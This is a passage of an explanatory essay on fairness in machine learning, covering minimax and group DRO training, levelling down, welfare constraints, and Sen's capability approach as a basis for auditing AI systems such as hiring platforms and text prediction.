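A designer could instead subtract the loss that no model can remove, which would bring $t$ back to 0.5. This makes sense for sharing out the harm that the choice of model causes, but less sense for helping those who end up worst off, because an unavoidable error can hurt as much as an avoidable one. It is also hard to know how much of a group's loss is unavoidable and how much comes from poor data about that group.

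Diana and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to minimise the mean loss while keeping every group's loss at or below a cap $\gamma$:

$$\min_h \; \epsilon(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_k(h) \le \gamma \;\text{ for every group } k$$

The cap can't be lower than the minimax loss, which is 1 in this example. Raising it to 1.1 allows $t$ to fall to 0.68 and cuts the mean loss from 1.00 to 0.53. This version uses a Lagrangian method like the one Ramirez and colleagues tested, with a separate weight for each group. Its guarantee is of little practical use, since coming within 0.01 for two groups could take about 250 billion rounds. But a designer can run the algorithm with several caps and see how much each improvement for the worst-served group would raise everyone else's loss.

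Some error rates need a cap because minimising them alone is trivial. A model that always predicts "no" has no false positives in any group. Diana and colleagues tested caps on the COMPAS data, which record whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping the rate at 5% for every group gave an overall error of 39%, and capping it at zero gave 44%.

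### Neural networks and regularisation

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the same objective to neural networks and called it group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. They wanted a model that would still work if the groups later appeared in different proportions. The worst possible mixture consists entirely of the worst-served group, so protecting against every mixture means minimising the largest group loss. Their algorithm updates the group weights and the network's parameters together as it goes through the data, instead of training a new model in each round. Each pass takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

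They used three tasks in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples:

- **Waterbirds.** The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs. Waterbirds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- **CelebA.** The network has to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
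- **MultiNLI.** The network has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often appear in contradictions, but not only there.

At first group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA and hardly any better on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, so every group's training loss was close to zero and changing each group's weight had little effect. On new CelebA images, both methods were right about 95% of the time on average but only 41.1% of the time for the worst group.

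The results changed when Sagawa and colleagues used stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either penalised large parameters heavily or stopped training early. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group, first for ordinary training and then for group DRO.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
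| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Regularisation alone often lowered accuracy on the worst group. A network that can't fit every example gets some wrong, and with ordinary training most of those errors fell in the rare groups. Group DRO shifted errors away from those groups, and with early stopping it lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

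The group with the largest training loss may not be the worst served on new data, because accuracy drops more for small groups. In one Waterbirds model, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the designer tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

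### Whether it beats simply balancing the data

A simpler remedy is to give every group the same total weight, or to train on equal numbers of examples from each. In the first version of the two-group example, equal weights give $t = 0.5$, as minimax does. When group 2 is harder to predict, equal weights still give $t = 0.5$, but minimax gives $t = 1$. Balancing corrects only for group size, so it can differ from minimax when some groups are harder to predict than others.

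Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, as in the example), the minimax solution also minimises some fixed weighting of the data, though finding that weighting is as hard as solving the original problem. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so such a weighting may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which minimax keeps the larger loss to 0.6, while minimising any weighted sum lets it reach 1.0.

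In a comparison by its developers, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than balanced sampling on Waterbirds (91.4% vs. 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% vs. 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% vs. 64.8%). On MultiNLI, balanced sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

More recent work still finds that group DRO makes large gains over ordinary training. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), it raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56% on US census income data. Its advantage over balancing is much less clear. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from group DRO and balanced sampling on four data sets. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews earlier findings and describes resampling and reweighting as competitive on common benchmarks, faster to train and free of extra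 settings to tune.

Balancing the training data sometimes works better than group DRO. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues trained networks to outline the heart on scans from 4,221 White people and only 15 Black people. Showing the Black participants' scans more often during training raised the median accuracy score for Black people from 0.846 to 0.891, while group DRO raised it to 0.865. Giving their scans more weight in the loss lowered it to 0.831. The comparison isn't exact, because group DRO used a different loss function from the other methods.

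How designers balance the data also affects worst-group accuracy. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), repeating or upweighting examples from small groups sometimes made that accuracy collapse during training. Discarding examples from the larger groups worked better on CelebA. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight for each example and retrains only the network's last layer. It outperformed group DRO while using fewer group labels.

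*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually beat retraining the last layer on balanced data. But group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data instead of a few, and methods that correct the shortcut directly improved performance more. A lower loss also doesn't always mean better predictions. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard group DRO reduced the average group loss but lowered two measures of prediction quality by 2.11 and 1.35 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A modified version raised both measures by 1.13 points.

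Theory also gives a reason to expect small gains. *Contextures* (2025) argues that reweighting methods, including group DRO, can't improve on ordinary training when a model has far more parameters than training examples, because the resulting models are too similar. This fits what Sagawa and colleagues saw before they added regularisation. The evidence for doing something about small groups is stronger than the evidence for group DRO in particular, so a designer should at least compare group DRO with balanced sampling.

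Choosing the groups can matter more than choosing the method. Alloula and colleagues built data sets in which a shortcut, such as a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, went with the correct answer in 95% of the training examples for one group and 80% for another. In the X-ray data, the groups were male and female patients. Models did noticeably better on one group than on the other, but balancing the two groups or running group DRO on them didn't help, because the shortcut stayed just as common in the reweighted data.

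The worse-served group's accuracy, averaged over the four data sets and both methods, was 70.5% with ordinary training, 69.4% when training used the two groups themselves, and 77.9% when it used groups defined by the shortcut and the correct answer. So the groups whose outcomes matter morally may not be the right ones to reweight in training, although they remain the right ones for judging the result. The experiments cover only bias from shortcuts, and the researchers knew the shortcut because they had introduced it.

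### Levelling down

Much work on algorithmic fairness requires parity across groups, such as equal error rates or equal rates of favourable decisions. A model can satisfy such a constraint by doing worse for one group without doing better for any other. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to equality.

Diana and colleagues show why minimax does at least as well as equal errors. If a model gives every group the same error rate, the highest group error rate of a minimax model can't exceed that rate, so no group does worse under minimax. In the bike-rental data, equalising errors raised them for winter and autumn without lowering them for any other season. On COMPAS, it raised every group's error rate, from between 29.5% and 32.5% under minimax to between 38% and 39%.

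Parity can also do harm without lowering a group's average. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes screening, which it assumes benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. In US survey data, 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients are above this threshold. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would then have tests whose burden outweighs the benefit, and some Asian patients who would benefit from screening would not be screened.

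Equalising the share of diabetes cases that go unscreened causes similar problems. At the common threshold, doctors would fail to screen 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both figures 0.7%. Fewer White patients with diabetes would go unscreened, so this isn't pure levelling down, but some people would again have needless tests and others would miss tests they need. Minimax would avoid the problem only if its loss counted needless tests as well as missed cases. If it counted only missed cases, the solution would be to screen everyone.

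Balancing the data can do this kind of harm too. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting consistently brought groups closer together but increased missed cases in the group where the condition was more common. That group's false negative rate rose by 6.1 percentage points when it was the minority (82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members) and by 2.0 points when it was the majority.

The same issue arises in clustering, where an algorithm sorts people around a small number of centres. A common fairness rule requires each group's share of every cluster to roughly match its share of the whole population. In *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025) note that this can place members of every group far from their centres. They combine distance and under- or over-representation into one penalty for each group and minimise the largest.

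### How ties let levelling down back in

Minimax doesn't always rule out levelling down. Suppose the two groups in the harder version of the example can now have different settings. Group 1 has a loss of $t_1^2$ and group 2 has a loss of $1 + (1-t_2)^2$. The sensible choice is $t_1 = 0$ and $t_2 = 1$, which gives losses of 0 and 1. But the largest loss is still 1 if $t_1$ is also 1, so minimax ranks the two choices equally. Parity is worse because it requires the second choice.

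Diana and colleagues' first algorithm would choose $t_1 = 0$, since group 1's weight never falls exactly to zero. But the objective doesn't require this, so a company that saved money by serving group 1 badly could set $t_1$ to 1 and still truthfully report that it had minimised the largest loss.

Such ties are impossible when only one set of group losses achieves the minimax value, because a model that was better for one group and worse for none would achieve that value with a different set of losses. Only one set achieves it when the two groups share $t$, since any change from the minimax setting raises the largest loss.

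In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove that their minimax classifier, the Rawls classifier, is efficient, by which they mean that it minimises some weighted sum of the groups' error rates with no negative weights. But weights can be zero, and a group with zero weight can have a higher error rate than necessary. In the example with separate settings, weights of 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2 make $t_1 = 1$ count as efficient.

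Shah and colleagues mention leximin as the full solution but use only its first step. Leximin would choose $t_1 = 0$, because it then compares the second-largest losses. Diana and colleagues' second version, with the cap set at the minimax loss, would also choose $t_1 = 0$, because it picks the lowest mean loss among the tied models. The two tie-breakers can disagree when there are more than two groups, since minimizing the mean can favour a large group over the second-worst-off group.

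### A floor on average welfare

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, take a different approach, which keeps prediction accuracy as the objective and adds a lower bound on social welfare. If $b_i$ is the benefit that person $i$ gets from a prediction, their model solves

$$\min_h \; L(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^{\,\alpha} \ge \tau$$

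where $L$ is the prediction loss and $\tau$ is the bound. They focus on values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, for which an extra unit of benefit counts for more when the recipient has less. Benefit depends on how the prediction compares with the truth. In their classification experiment, a person who deserves a favourable prediction and doesn't get it has a benefit of 0, a correct prediction gives 1, and an undeserved favourable prediction gives 1.5.

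The bound applies to an average over individuals, so it doesn't guarantee any particular person or group a minimum. Heidari and colleagues appeal to Rawls's veil of ignorance, but the person choosing behind their veil reasons as Harsanyi's does. Maximin and leximin appear only as the limit when $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity.

In one of Heidari and colleagues' examples, model A gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, while model D gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. A is better under strict equality because everyone gets the same benefit, and under maximin because the worst-off person gets 0.02 more than under D. Their measure ranks D higher because it is much better for four people and slightly worse for one. With these numbers, $\alpha$ would have to fall to about −64 for the formula to rank A higher.

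In tests on COMPAS and on data about crime in US communities, raising $\tau$ reduced inequality between individuals and narrowed the differences in error rates between racial groups, but made predictions less accurate. In both tests, the model's intercept, a constant that enters every person's prediction, kept rising with $\tau$. The method therefore met high bounds largely by making predictions more favourable for everyone. On COMPAS, it also changed the effect of being male from unfavourable to favourable.

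This doesn't level anyone down, but whether it makes people better off depends on what happens after the prediction. The formula counts an overly optimistic prediction as a benefit, but a borrower who gets a loan because of one may be unable to repay it.

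## The case for measuring what people are able to do and be

Minimax training and Rawls's difference principle both need a way to tell who is badly off. Minimax training compares groups by their prediction errors, and Rawls compared people by their primary goods. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) objected to primary goods because people differ in what they can do with them. He also thought satisfaction was an inadequate measure, because people can be content with very little.

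### Equal goods and hidden deprivation

Sen's main example is a disabled person who gets half as much satisfaction as someone else from the same income. Suppose the two have $100 to share, and satisfaction rises with the square root of income, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Three rules then each give a different division of the money.

| Rule | Disabled person | Other person |
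|---|---|---|
| Largest total satisfaction | $20 | $80 |
| Leximin applied to satisfaction | $80 | $20 |
| Difference principle | $50 | $50 |

Maximising total satisfaction leaves the disabled person with less money, as well as less satisfaction from any given amount. Sen argued that a utilitarian has to cut disabled people's share whenever they gain less from extra money, though he didn't claim that they always do.

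Unlike the difference principle, leximin gives the disabled person priority, but only because he is less satisfied. Sen supposes that this person has a cheerful temperament, or low aspirations, or expects a reward in the afterlife, and so is as satisfied as anyone else. Leximin no longer gives him priority, and the difference principle still ignores his disability. If he still has a claim to help, it must rest on something other than satisfaction or goods. Sen suggests basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, get enough food, and take part in the life of the community. Sen sees this as an extension of Rawls's approach and mentions leximin of basic capabilities as one possible rule.

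Contentment of this kind is often a response to hardship. In a later passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sen describes beggars, landless labourers and overworked servants who come to terms with their situation to survive it. People may stop wanting what they can't expect to get. An algorithm trained only on ratings or complaints could therefore treat them badly with little sign of it in the data.

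Sen accused Rawls of "fetishism" for treating goods as if they were the advantage itself, when the advantage lies in what they do for people. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) quotes a similar observation by Adam Smith, that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen but an eighteenth-century day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The capability to appear in public without shame therefore requires different goods in different societies.

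National income figures can also mislead. Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, compared China, where income per head was $310 in 1984 and life expectancy was 69, with South Africa, where the figures were $2,340 and 54. He attributed part of the gap to income inequality in South Africa. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that average income is an unreliable measure than that individuals differ in what they can do with the same income.

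### From goods to a capability set

Sen's formal sketch has three steps. First, goods have characteristics that don't depend on who owns them. A loaf of bread contains the same nutrients whoever eats it. Second, a person turns these characteristics into functionings, usually in one of several possible ways, and the result varies between people. Two people with different metabolic rates can eat the same food and end up differently nourished. Third, the capability set contains every combination of functionings that a person could choose.

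In symbols, let $X_i$ be the bundles of goods that person $i$ can obtain, $c(x)$ the characteristics of bundle $x$, and $F_i$ the ways in which that person can use them. The capability set is

$$Q_i = \{\, f(c(x)) : x \in X_i,\; f \in F_i \,\}$$

Suppose a city gives Tom and Maya the same transport subsidy of $120 a month, and neither has other money for travel. Tom can take the bus, which costs $6 for a return trip. Maya uses a wheelchair and the buses have steps, so she has to take an accessible taxi, which costs $30. Let $w$ be the number of return trips to work each month and $s$ the number of return trips to see friends. Their capability sets contain all the whole-number combinations that satisfy

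$$\text{Tom: } w+s \le 20 \qquad\qquad \text{Maya: } w+s \le 4$$

Tom can get to work on all 20 working days of the month, while Maya can get there on four. They would be equal on a measure of resources, and might be equal on a survey of satisfaction if Maya has got used to staying at home. Even a record of their journeys could miss the difference, because if both work from home and visit friends four times a month, their functionings are identical. Basu and López-Calva therefore hold that an assessment needs both the set of functionings a person could choose from and the combination they chose.

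Counting options isn't a reliable way to compare capability, so Tom's 231 combinations and Maya's 15 don't by themselves show that Tom has more of it. Sen gives the example of eliminating malaria, which increases the capability of everyone in the area without adding to their options, since they can no longer choose to live with malaria.

Maya's set lies entirely inside Tom's, so he can do everything she can and more. Ranking them would be harder if each could reach somewhere valuable that the other couldn't. *Sen on well being* (2011) explains that turning a list of functionings into a single number requires a valuation function, which specifies how much each functioning matters.

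The city could make the two sets equal by raising Maya's subsidy to $600 or by running buses that she can board for $6. The second remedy changes the buses, not Maya or her income. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) makes a similar point about bicycles, which are much more useful to people in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, than to people in a desert.

### Who chooses the capabilities

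The example of Tom and Maya includes only trips to work and to friends, but in a real assessment someone has to decide which capabilities matter. Sen leaves the choice to public reasoning and democratic procedures, because he thinks the people concerned should decide what is valuable in their lives. He doesn't expect them to agree on everything. Suppose four people think that a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health. All four prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. But if they have to choose either seven units of literacy or two units of health, the first two people choose literacy and the others choose health.

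Sen's own objection to satisfaction as a measure also applies to public reasoning. Lundgard notes that people may undervalue capabilities they have never had, so those with the most to gain may not ask for them.

Nussbaum avoids this problem by giving a list. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She holds that a life without any one of them falls short of human dignity, and that governments must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each. Ratti and Graves observe that it isn't clear what this level is.

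The list is abstract, but it can help identify harms that have little to do with error rates. Lundgard suggests that if a lender refuses a loan without giving a reason, the applicant can't use the decision to plan, which limits practical reason. If the applicant can't contest the refusal, they also lose some control over their environment, and both harms can occur even when the refusal is correct.

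Anderson starts from relations between citizens instead. In her version, people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and take part as equals in a democracy. Equal citizenship depends on health, education, self-respect and fair economic conditions as well as voting. This standard gives a reason to include some capabilities and leave out others, which Sen's version deliberately doesn't. Maya's journeys to work would probably qualify, while trips to a holiday resort probably would not. However, the standard may overlook suffering that doesn't affect anyone's standing as a citizen.

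### The case for staying with resources

Rawls had chosen to postpone the question of disability before Sen's lecture. He wanted to start with principles for people who can all cooperate fully in society, and warned that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity and anxiety. In the lecture, Sen replied that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argued that the problem extends beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size.

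Rawls also objected to the capability approach on grounds of neutrality. He held that justice should give people fair access to general-purpose resources and leave them to pursue their own idea of a good life. Measuring what they can achieve seems to require the state to decide which achievements are worthwhile. Sen replied that people with the same resources and the same idea of a good life may still be unequally able to live it. This shows that equal resources can have unequal effects, but not that a list of capabilities is neutral. Aiming at capabilities instead of functionings helps because people don't have to use opportunities they don't value, but someone still has to decide which opportunities to provide.

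In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, Pogge argues that capability theorists have exaggerated how much their view differs from resourcism, which measures advantage by resources. Resourcists can consider what people have access to as well as what they own, and can count education, healthcare and public goods alongside money. They can therefore object to a public bus service that Tom can use and Maya can't. The remaining disagreement, in Pogge's view, is that capability theorists want a public standard of justice to take account of how well each person's body and mind can turn resources into functionings, and resourcists don't.

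Resourcists can still provide for special needs. Lundgard cites Pogge for the idea that governments can pay extra benefits for disability, age or unemployment while keeping resources as the measure. Maya could then get her $600. But the city can set that figure only by finding out what she can do with $120, so it relies on some information about capability. It can still avoid assessing each person separately, since a broad category such as "wheelchair user" may be enough.

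Pogge wants a standard that people can apply and check in public. Incomes are easy to compare, but comparing two people's capabilities takes much more information, some of it private, and the answer may be unclear when their circumstances differ. Lundgard describes this as a tension between publicity and sensitivity. A measure that ignores people's circumstances is easier to verify, but it can miss the injustice it was meant to find. He would accept a less exact measure if it did more to improve people's capabilities, and hopes that involving the people affected would make it legitimate. That may work for judging a bus service, but a company could use a vague measure to defend whatever system it already has.

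Pogge also worries that the capability approach stigmatises people with fewer natural abilities. Anderson replies to him in her chapter on justifying the approach. According to the Diversity Reading List, an online catalogue of philosophy texts, she argues that capability is objective enough to serve as a public standard and that it deals better than resources do with discrimination against disabled people. Lundgard points out that compensation can also stigmatise disabled people by suggesting that they are pitiful. A larger payment also does not help someone whose employer refuses to adapt the workplace.

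### Whether accuracy is a resource

Lundgard's main claim is that the usual measures in machine learning are like resources and have the same weakness. A count of places or loans, like a model's accuracy for a group, is a single number that is easy to check and rank, but it measures a means to what people want and not the thing itself. He supports the claim with two partly hypothetical case studies that include no new measurements.

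The first concerns job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed, whose algorithms pick out promising candidates and send them timed tests. Lundgard charitably supposes that an algorithm shares these tests fairly and even sends more of them to groups that employers have discriminated against. However many tests a blind candidate receives, they may still be unable to complete one that isn't compatible with their screen reader, software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille. Time limits add another complication, because screen-reader users may take longer to navigate a website but can read text much faster than sighted people. These barriers matter because employment is already low among disabled adults in the United States. In 2018, 19% had jobs, compared with 66% of other adults.

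The second case is a system by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) that suggests the next word as someone types. Such systems tend to be less accurate for speakers of African-American English than for speakers of standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues treated accuracy as the resource and used maximin to improve it for the worst-served group. Lundgard asks whether these speakers would want that. They might welcome it, since messaging apps often mark their words as misspelled. But some use the dialect partly to express solidarity and resist the dominant language, and might find a phone's imitation of it insulting. The researchers tested the system on anonymous online workers, whom they asked to respond as if they spoke one dialect or the other, so the test can't show what actual speakers prefer.

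Lundgard claims only that accuracy resembles resources. Rawls's primary goods include rights and opportunities as well as income, so accuracy is closer to income alone, and Lundgard expects Sen's criticism to apply to accuracy with even more force. He also admits that it isn't clear whether a person can possess or use accuracy.

The analogy works best when a person has to do something with a prediction before it benefits them. Two patients may get the same correct diagnosis, but only one may be able to travel to the hospital for treatment. The analogy works less well when an error directly takes away a capability. If a court detains someone because a model wrongly predicts that they will reoffend, that person immediately loses freedom of movement. In that setting, a group's false positive rate comes close to measuring how often its members lose that freedom because of an error.

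Accuracy is a worse measure than income in another respect, because greater accuracy for a group can harm its members, while more money seldom harms the person who receives it. Lundgard gives the example of facial recognition, where better accuracy for a minority may lead to more surveillance of them. Minimax loss could then make the worst-served group worse off, even if it worked as intended.

Neither case shows that Rawls's theory is wrong. Lundgard concedes that the text-prediction system applied the difference principle without the principles that come before it, and in a setting Rawls never intended it for. Applying the theory more fully might give better results. The inaccessible test would violate fair equality of opportunity if that principle covered disability, though Pogge notes that Rawls's own version covers only the social class in which people grew up.

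Lundgard's suggestions for the text-prediction system partly return to the measure Sen rejected. One capability he proposes is having an enjoyable experience, as shown by users' comments or ratings, but people who are used to poor suggestions may rate them highly. Another is being able to customise or contest the suggestions, which fits Sen's idea better. If speakers of African-American English could turn the suggestions off, more accurate suggestions would add to their options without being forced on anyone.

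## Capability floors and indices as tests for a system

To test a system against a list of capabilities, a designer has to set a minimum for each capability or combine them into a score. The two methods can lead to opposite verdicts on the same change to the system.

### The floor as a constraint

Let $q_{ij}(x)$ be the level of capability $j$ that person $i$ has under policy $x$, and let $\theta_j$ be the floor for that capability. The system keeps its ordinary objective $f$, such as profit or average accuracy, but may choose only among policies that keep everyone at or above every floor:

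$$\max_x \; f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_{ij}(x) \ge \theta_j \;\text{ for every person } i \text{ and capability } j$$

Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to choose who receives them. The company has to weigh the health benefits of the meals against their cost and against cheaper help, such as nutritional advice. Guaranteeing everyone access to one nutritious meal a day would narrow this problem and make it easier to solve.

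*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lets a capability floor vary with a person's characteristics, because a profound disability can put some levels out of reach, but not with a society's wealth or customs. The exception for disability is risky. In the earlier example of Maya, who uses a wheelchair, the city could blame her disability for keeping her off buses with steps, and lower her floor instead of changing the buses.

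### When the floors are out of reach

Suppose four patients can get 6, 5, 3 and 0 nutritious meals a week on their own, and the floor is 7. Together they need 14 more, but the company can deliver only 7. No way of dividing the meals satisfies the constraint, so the company needs a rule for sharing out the shortfall.

| Rule | Meals delivered | Meals each patient ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Bring as many patients as possible up to the floor | 1, 2, 4, 0 | 7, 7, 7, 0 |
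| Minimise the largest shortfall | 0, 0, 2, 5 | 6, 5, 5, 5 |

The first rule favours patients who are already close to the floor and leaves the fourth patient with nothing. Minimising the total shortfall gives no reason to prefer either rule, because the total is seven meals under both.

Minimising the largest shortfall is maximin applied to capabilities, and it has the same drawback. If the fourth patient lives so far away that delivering a meal to him costs three times as much as an ordinary delivery, the rule requires spending six-sevenths of the budget on two meals for him. The same money would buy six meals for the others.

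With more than one capability, the company also has to compare shortfalls of different kinds. It could express each as a proportion of its floor and minimise the largest:

$$\min_x \; \max_{i,j} \; \frac{\theta_j - q_{ij}(x)}{\theta_j}$$

This treats being halfway to the floor for health as just as bad as being halfway to the floor for play. Floors make such comparisons unnecessary only when everyone can reach all the floors.

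London and Heidari suggest a weaker duty towards people already below a floor, which is at least not to reduce their access to basic capabilities further. The company can always meet this duty, even when meals are scarce, but it can do so by delivering nothing, because the duty does not require it to improve these people's access.

### An index of what people lack

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method for measuring poverty in several dimensions at once. The United Nations Development Programme uses it in the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. It works as follows:

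1. Choose a list of items and a minimum for each, and record which items each person lacks.
2. Give each item a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and add up the weights of the items each person lacks.
3. Count a person as poor if this total reaches a second cutoff.
4. Multiply the share of people who are poor, $H$, by the average total among poor people, $A$, which is known as the intensity of their poverty.

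$$M_0 = H \times A$$

An auditor could apply the same arithmetic to a hiring platform. The auditor might check whether applicants can complete the test, reach a human recruiter, understand the result, contest it and correct their data. Suppose these five items have equal weights and four applicants lack 0, 1, 3 and 4 of them. With a cutoff of 40%, anyone who lacks at least two items counts as poor, so half the applicants are poor and $H$ is 0.5. The two poor applicants lack 60% and 80% of the items, so $A$ is 0.7 and the index is 0.35.

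The index reflects some changes that a simple count of poor people does not. If the fourth applicant loses the one item she still has, half the applicants are still poor, but the index rises to 0.40. An auditor can also break the index down by group and by item to see who is worst served and what they lack.

Like any average, the index lets one person's gain make up for another's loss.

| Change | Items lacked | Index |
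|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0.35 |
| Third applicant gains one item, fourth loses one | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 0.35 |
| Third applicant gains two items, fourth loses one | 0, 1, 1, 5 | 0.25 |
| First applicant loses one item | 1, 1, 3, 4 | 0.35 |

In the third row, the redesign takes away everything the fourth applicant had left, yet the index improves by more than a quarter. In the last row, the first applicant's loss doesn't affect the index, because one missing item is below the cutoff. Floors on all five items would forbid both losses, whatever anyone else gained.

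The platform fails the capability floors from the start because three of the four applicants lack at least one item. A pass-or-fail test can't register progress or rank two systems that both fail, but an index can. The two methods are equivalent if lacking a single item counts as deprivation and the index must be zero, since everyone must then meet every floor. A sensible approach would be to compare designs with the index and reject any design that takes an item away from someone.

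### Conditions for affecting a person at all

London and Heidari use floors to define when a system may affect someone's life. From person $i$'s capability set $Q_i$, they keep only the combinations of functionings that meet all the thresholds at once:

$$Q_i^* = \{\, b \in Q_i : r(b) \ge \theta_i \,\}$$

Here $r(b)$ rates how much of each basic capability a combination $b$ provides, and $\theta_i$ lists the person's thresholds. They suggest using Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the basic ones. Their first condition is that no interaction may empty this set for a person whose set was not already empty.

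This test is stricter than checking each capability separately. Maya's subsidy pays for four return trips a month. Suppose the floors are three trips to work and two to see friends. She can reach either floor but not both, so the set of options that meet every floor is empty for her. A survey with separate questions about work and friends would not detect this problem.

The second condition protects people's own plans. London and Heidari score each combination separately against each of a person's goals, because some people don't accept that all their goals fit on one scale. A combination is maximal if no other available one is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Let $M(Q_i, v_i)$ be the set of maximal combinations, where $v_i$ gives the scores, and let $Q_i'$ be the capability set after the interaction. The condition is

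$$\text{for every } b \in M(Q_i, v_i) \text{ there is a } b' \in Q_i' \text{ with } v_i(b') \ge v_i(b)$$

Suppose Maya's goals are to get to work and to see friends, and the city replaces her subsidy with a free shuttle to work on all 20 working days. She can now make 20 trips a month instead of 4. The change still fails the second condition, because she used to be able to visit friends four times a month and now can't visit them at all. Adding the shuttle while keeping the subsidy would satisfy the condition.

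The condition works well for a product that affects only its user, but badly for decisions that favor one person over another. Moving a clinic appointment from one patient to another can violate it, no matter how much greater the second patient's need is. London and Heidari say that people are entitled only to plans that respect others' basic entitlements, but their formula omits this limit. They also leave open how to rank the interests of different people, so their model can't replace a rule for distribution.

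### Telling assistance from interference

London and Heidari distinguish between weak and meaningful benefits. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone to play music gives them a new option, but a trivial one for most people. A benefit is meaningful if it improves someone's basic capabilities or helps them pursue their considered goals, and London and Heidari call only meaningful benefits assistance. Planning relief routes after an earthquake can improve people's basic capabilities, and software that builds a website from plain-language instructions can help a small business owner pursue their goals.

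They then describe several ways in which one person can use a system to steer another.

| Interaction | What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Imposes what they think is good for someone, without adequate grounds | A son installs a monitor for a mother who values privacy more than safety |
| Coercion | Uses force or threatens to make someone worse off, with no right to do so | He threatens to stop helping her if she refuses the monitor |
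| Deception | Controls what someone knows in order to shape their choice | He hides how much the monitor records |
| Exploitation | Steers someone for material gain, regardless of their goals | A platform profits from use that harms its users' health |
| Domination | Has enough power to get the choice they want, whatever the person values | Whoever controls a feed uses it to move voters towards a cause |

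London and Heidari treat domination as the general category that includes paternalism and exploitation, while coercion and deception are common means to either.

Paternalism can be justified, and it then counts as assistance. Their example is a woman who wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in conversation that she boards a downtown train, until her friend pulls her off. They require that:

- the friend knows what she would choose if she were well informed and thinking clearly;
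- she is unaware of some fact that would change her choice;
- there is no way to tell her in time;
- the intervention doesn't burden her more than the mistake would.

A system will rarely meet the first requirement, because it observes what people choose, and their choices may reflect a passing desire. London and Heidari's more convincing examples are restrictions that people set for themselves, such as software that blocks messages while they are drunk or disconnects calls from likely scammers.

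These distinctions identify wrongs that don't show up in error rates. Even if the mother's monitor never missed a fall or raised a false alarm, her son would still be coercing her. But applying the distinctions requires knowing people's motives, rights and values, which no system's logs contain. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and say they don't currently intend anyone to automate it.

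London and Heidari's treatment of exploitation relies heavily on the floor for affiliation, one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. An unfair offer can leave someone better off, so it needn't reduce their options. To count such an offer as a violation, London and Heidari hold that affiliation includes being treated fairly as an equal. An auditor must therefore decide what a fair deal would be before determining whether someone is above that floor.

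### Building capabilities into the design process

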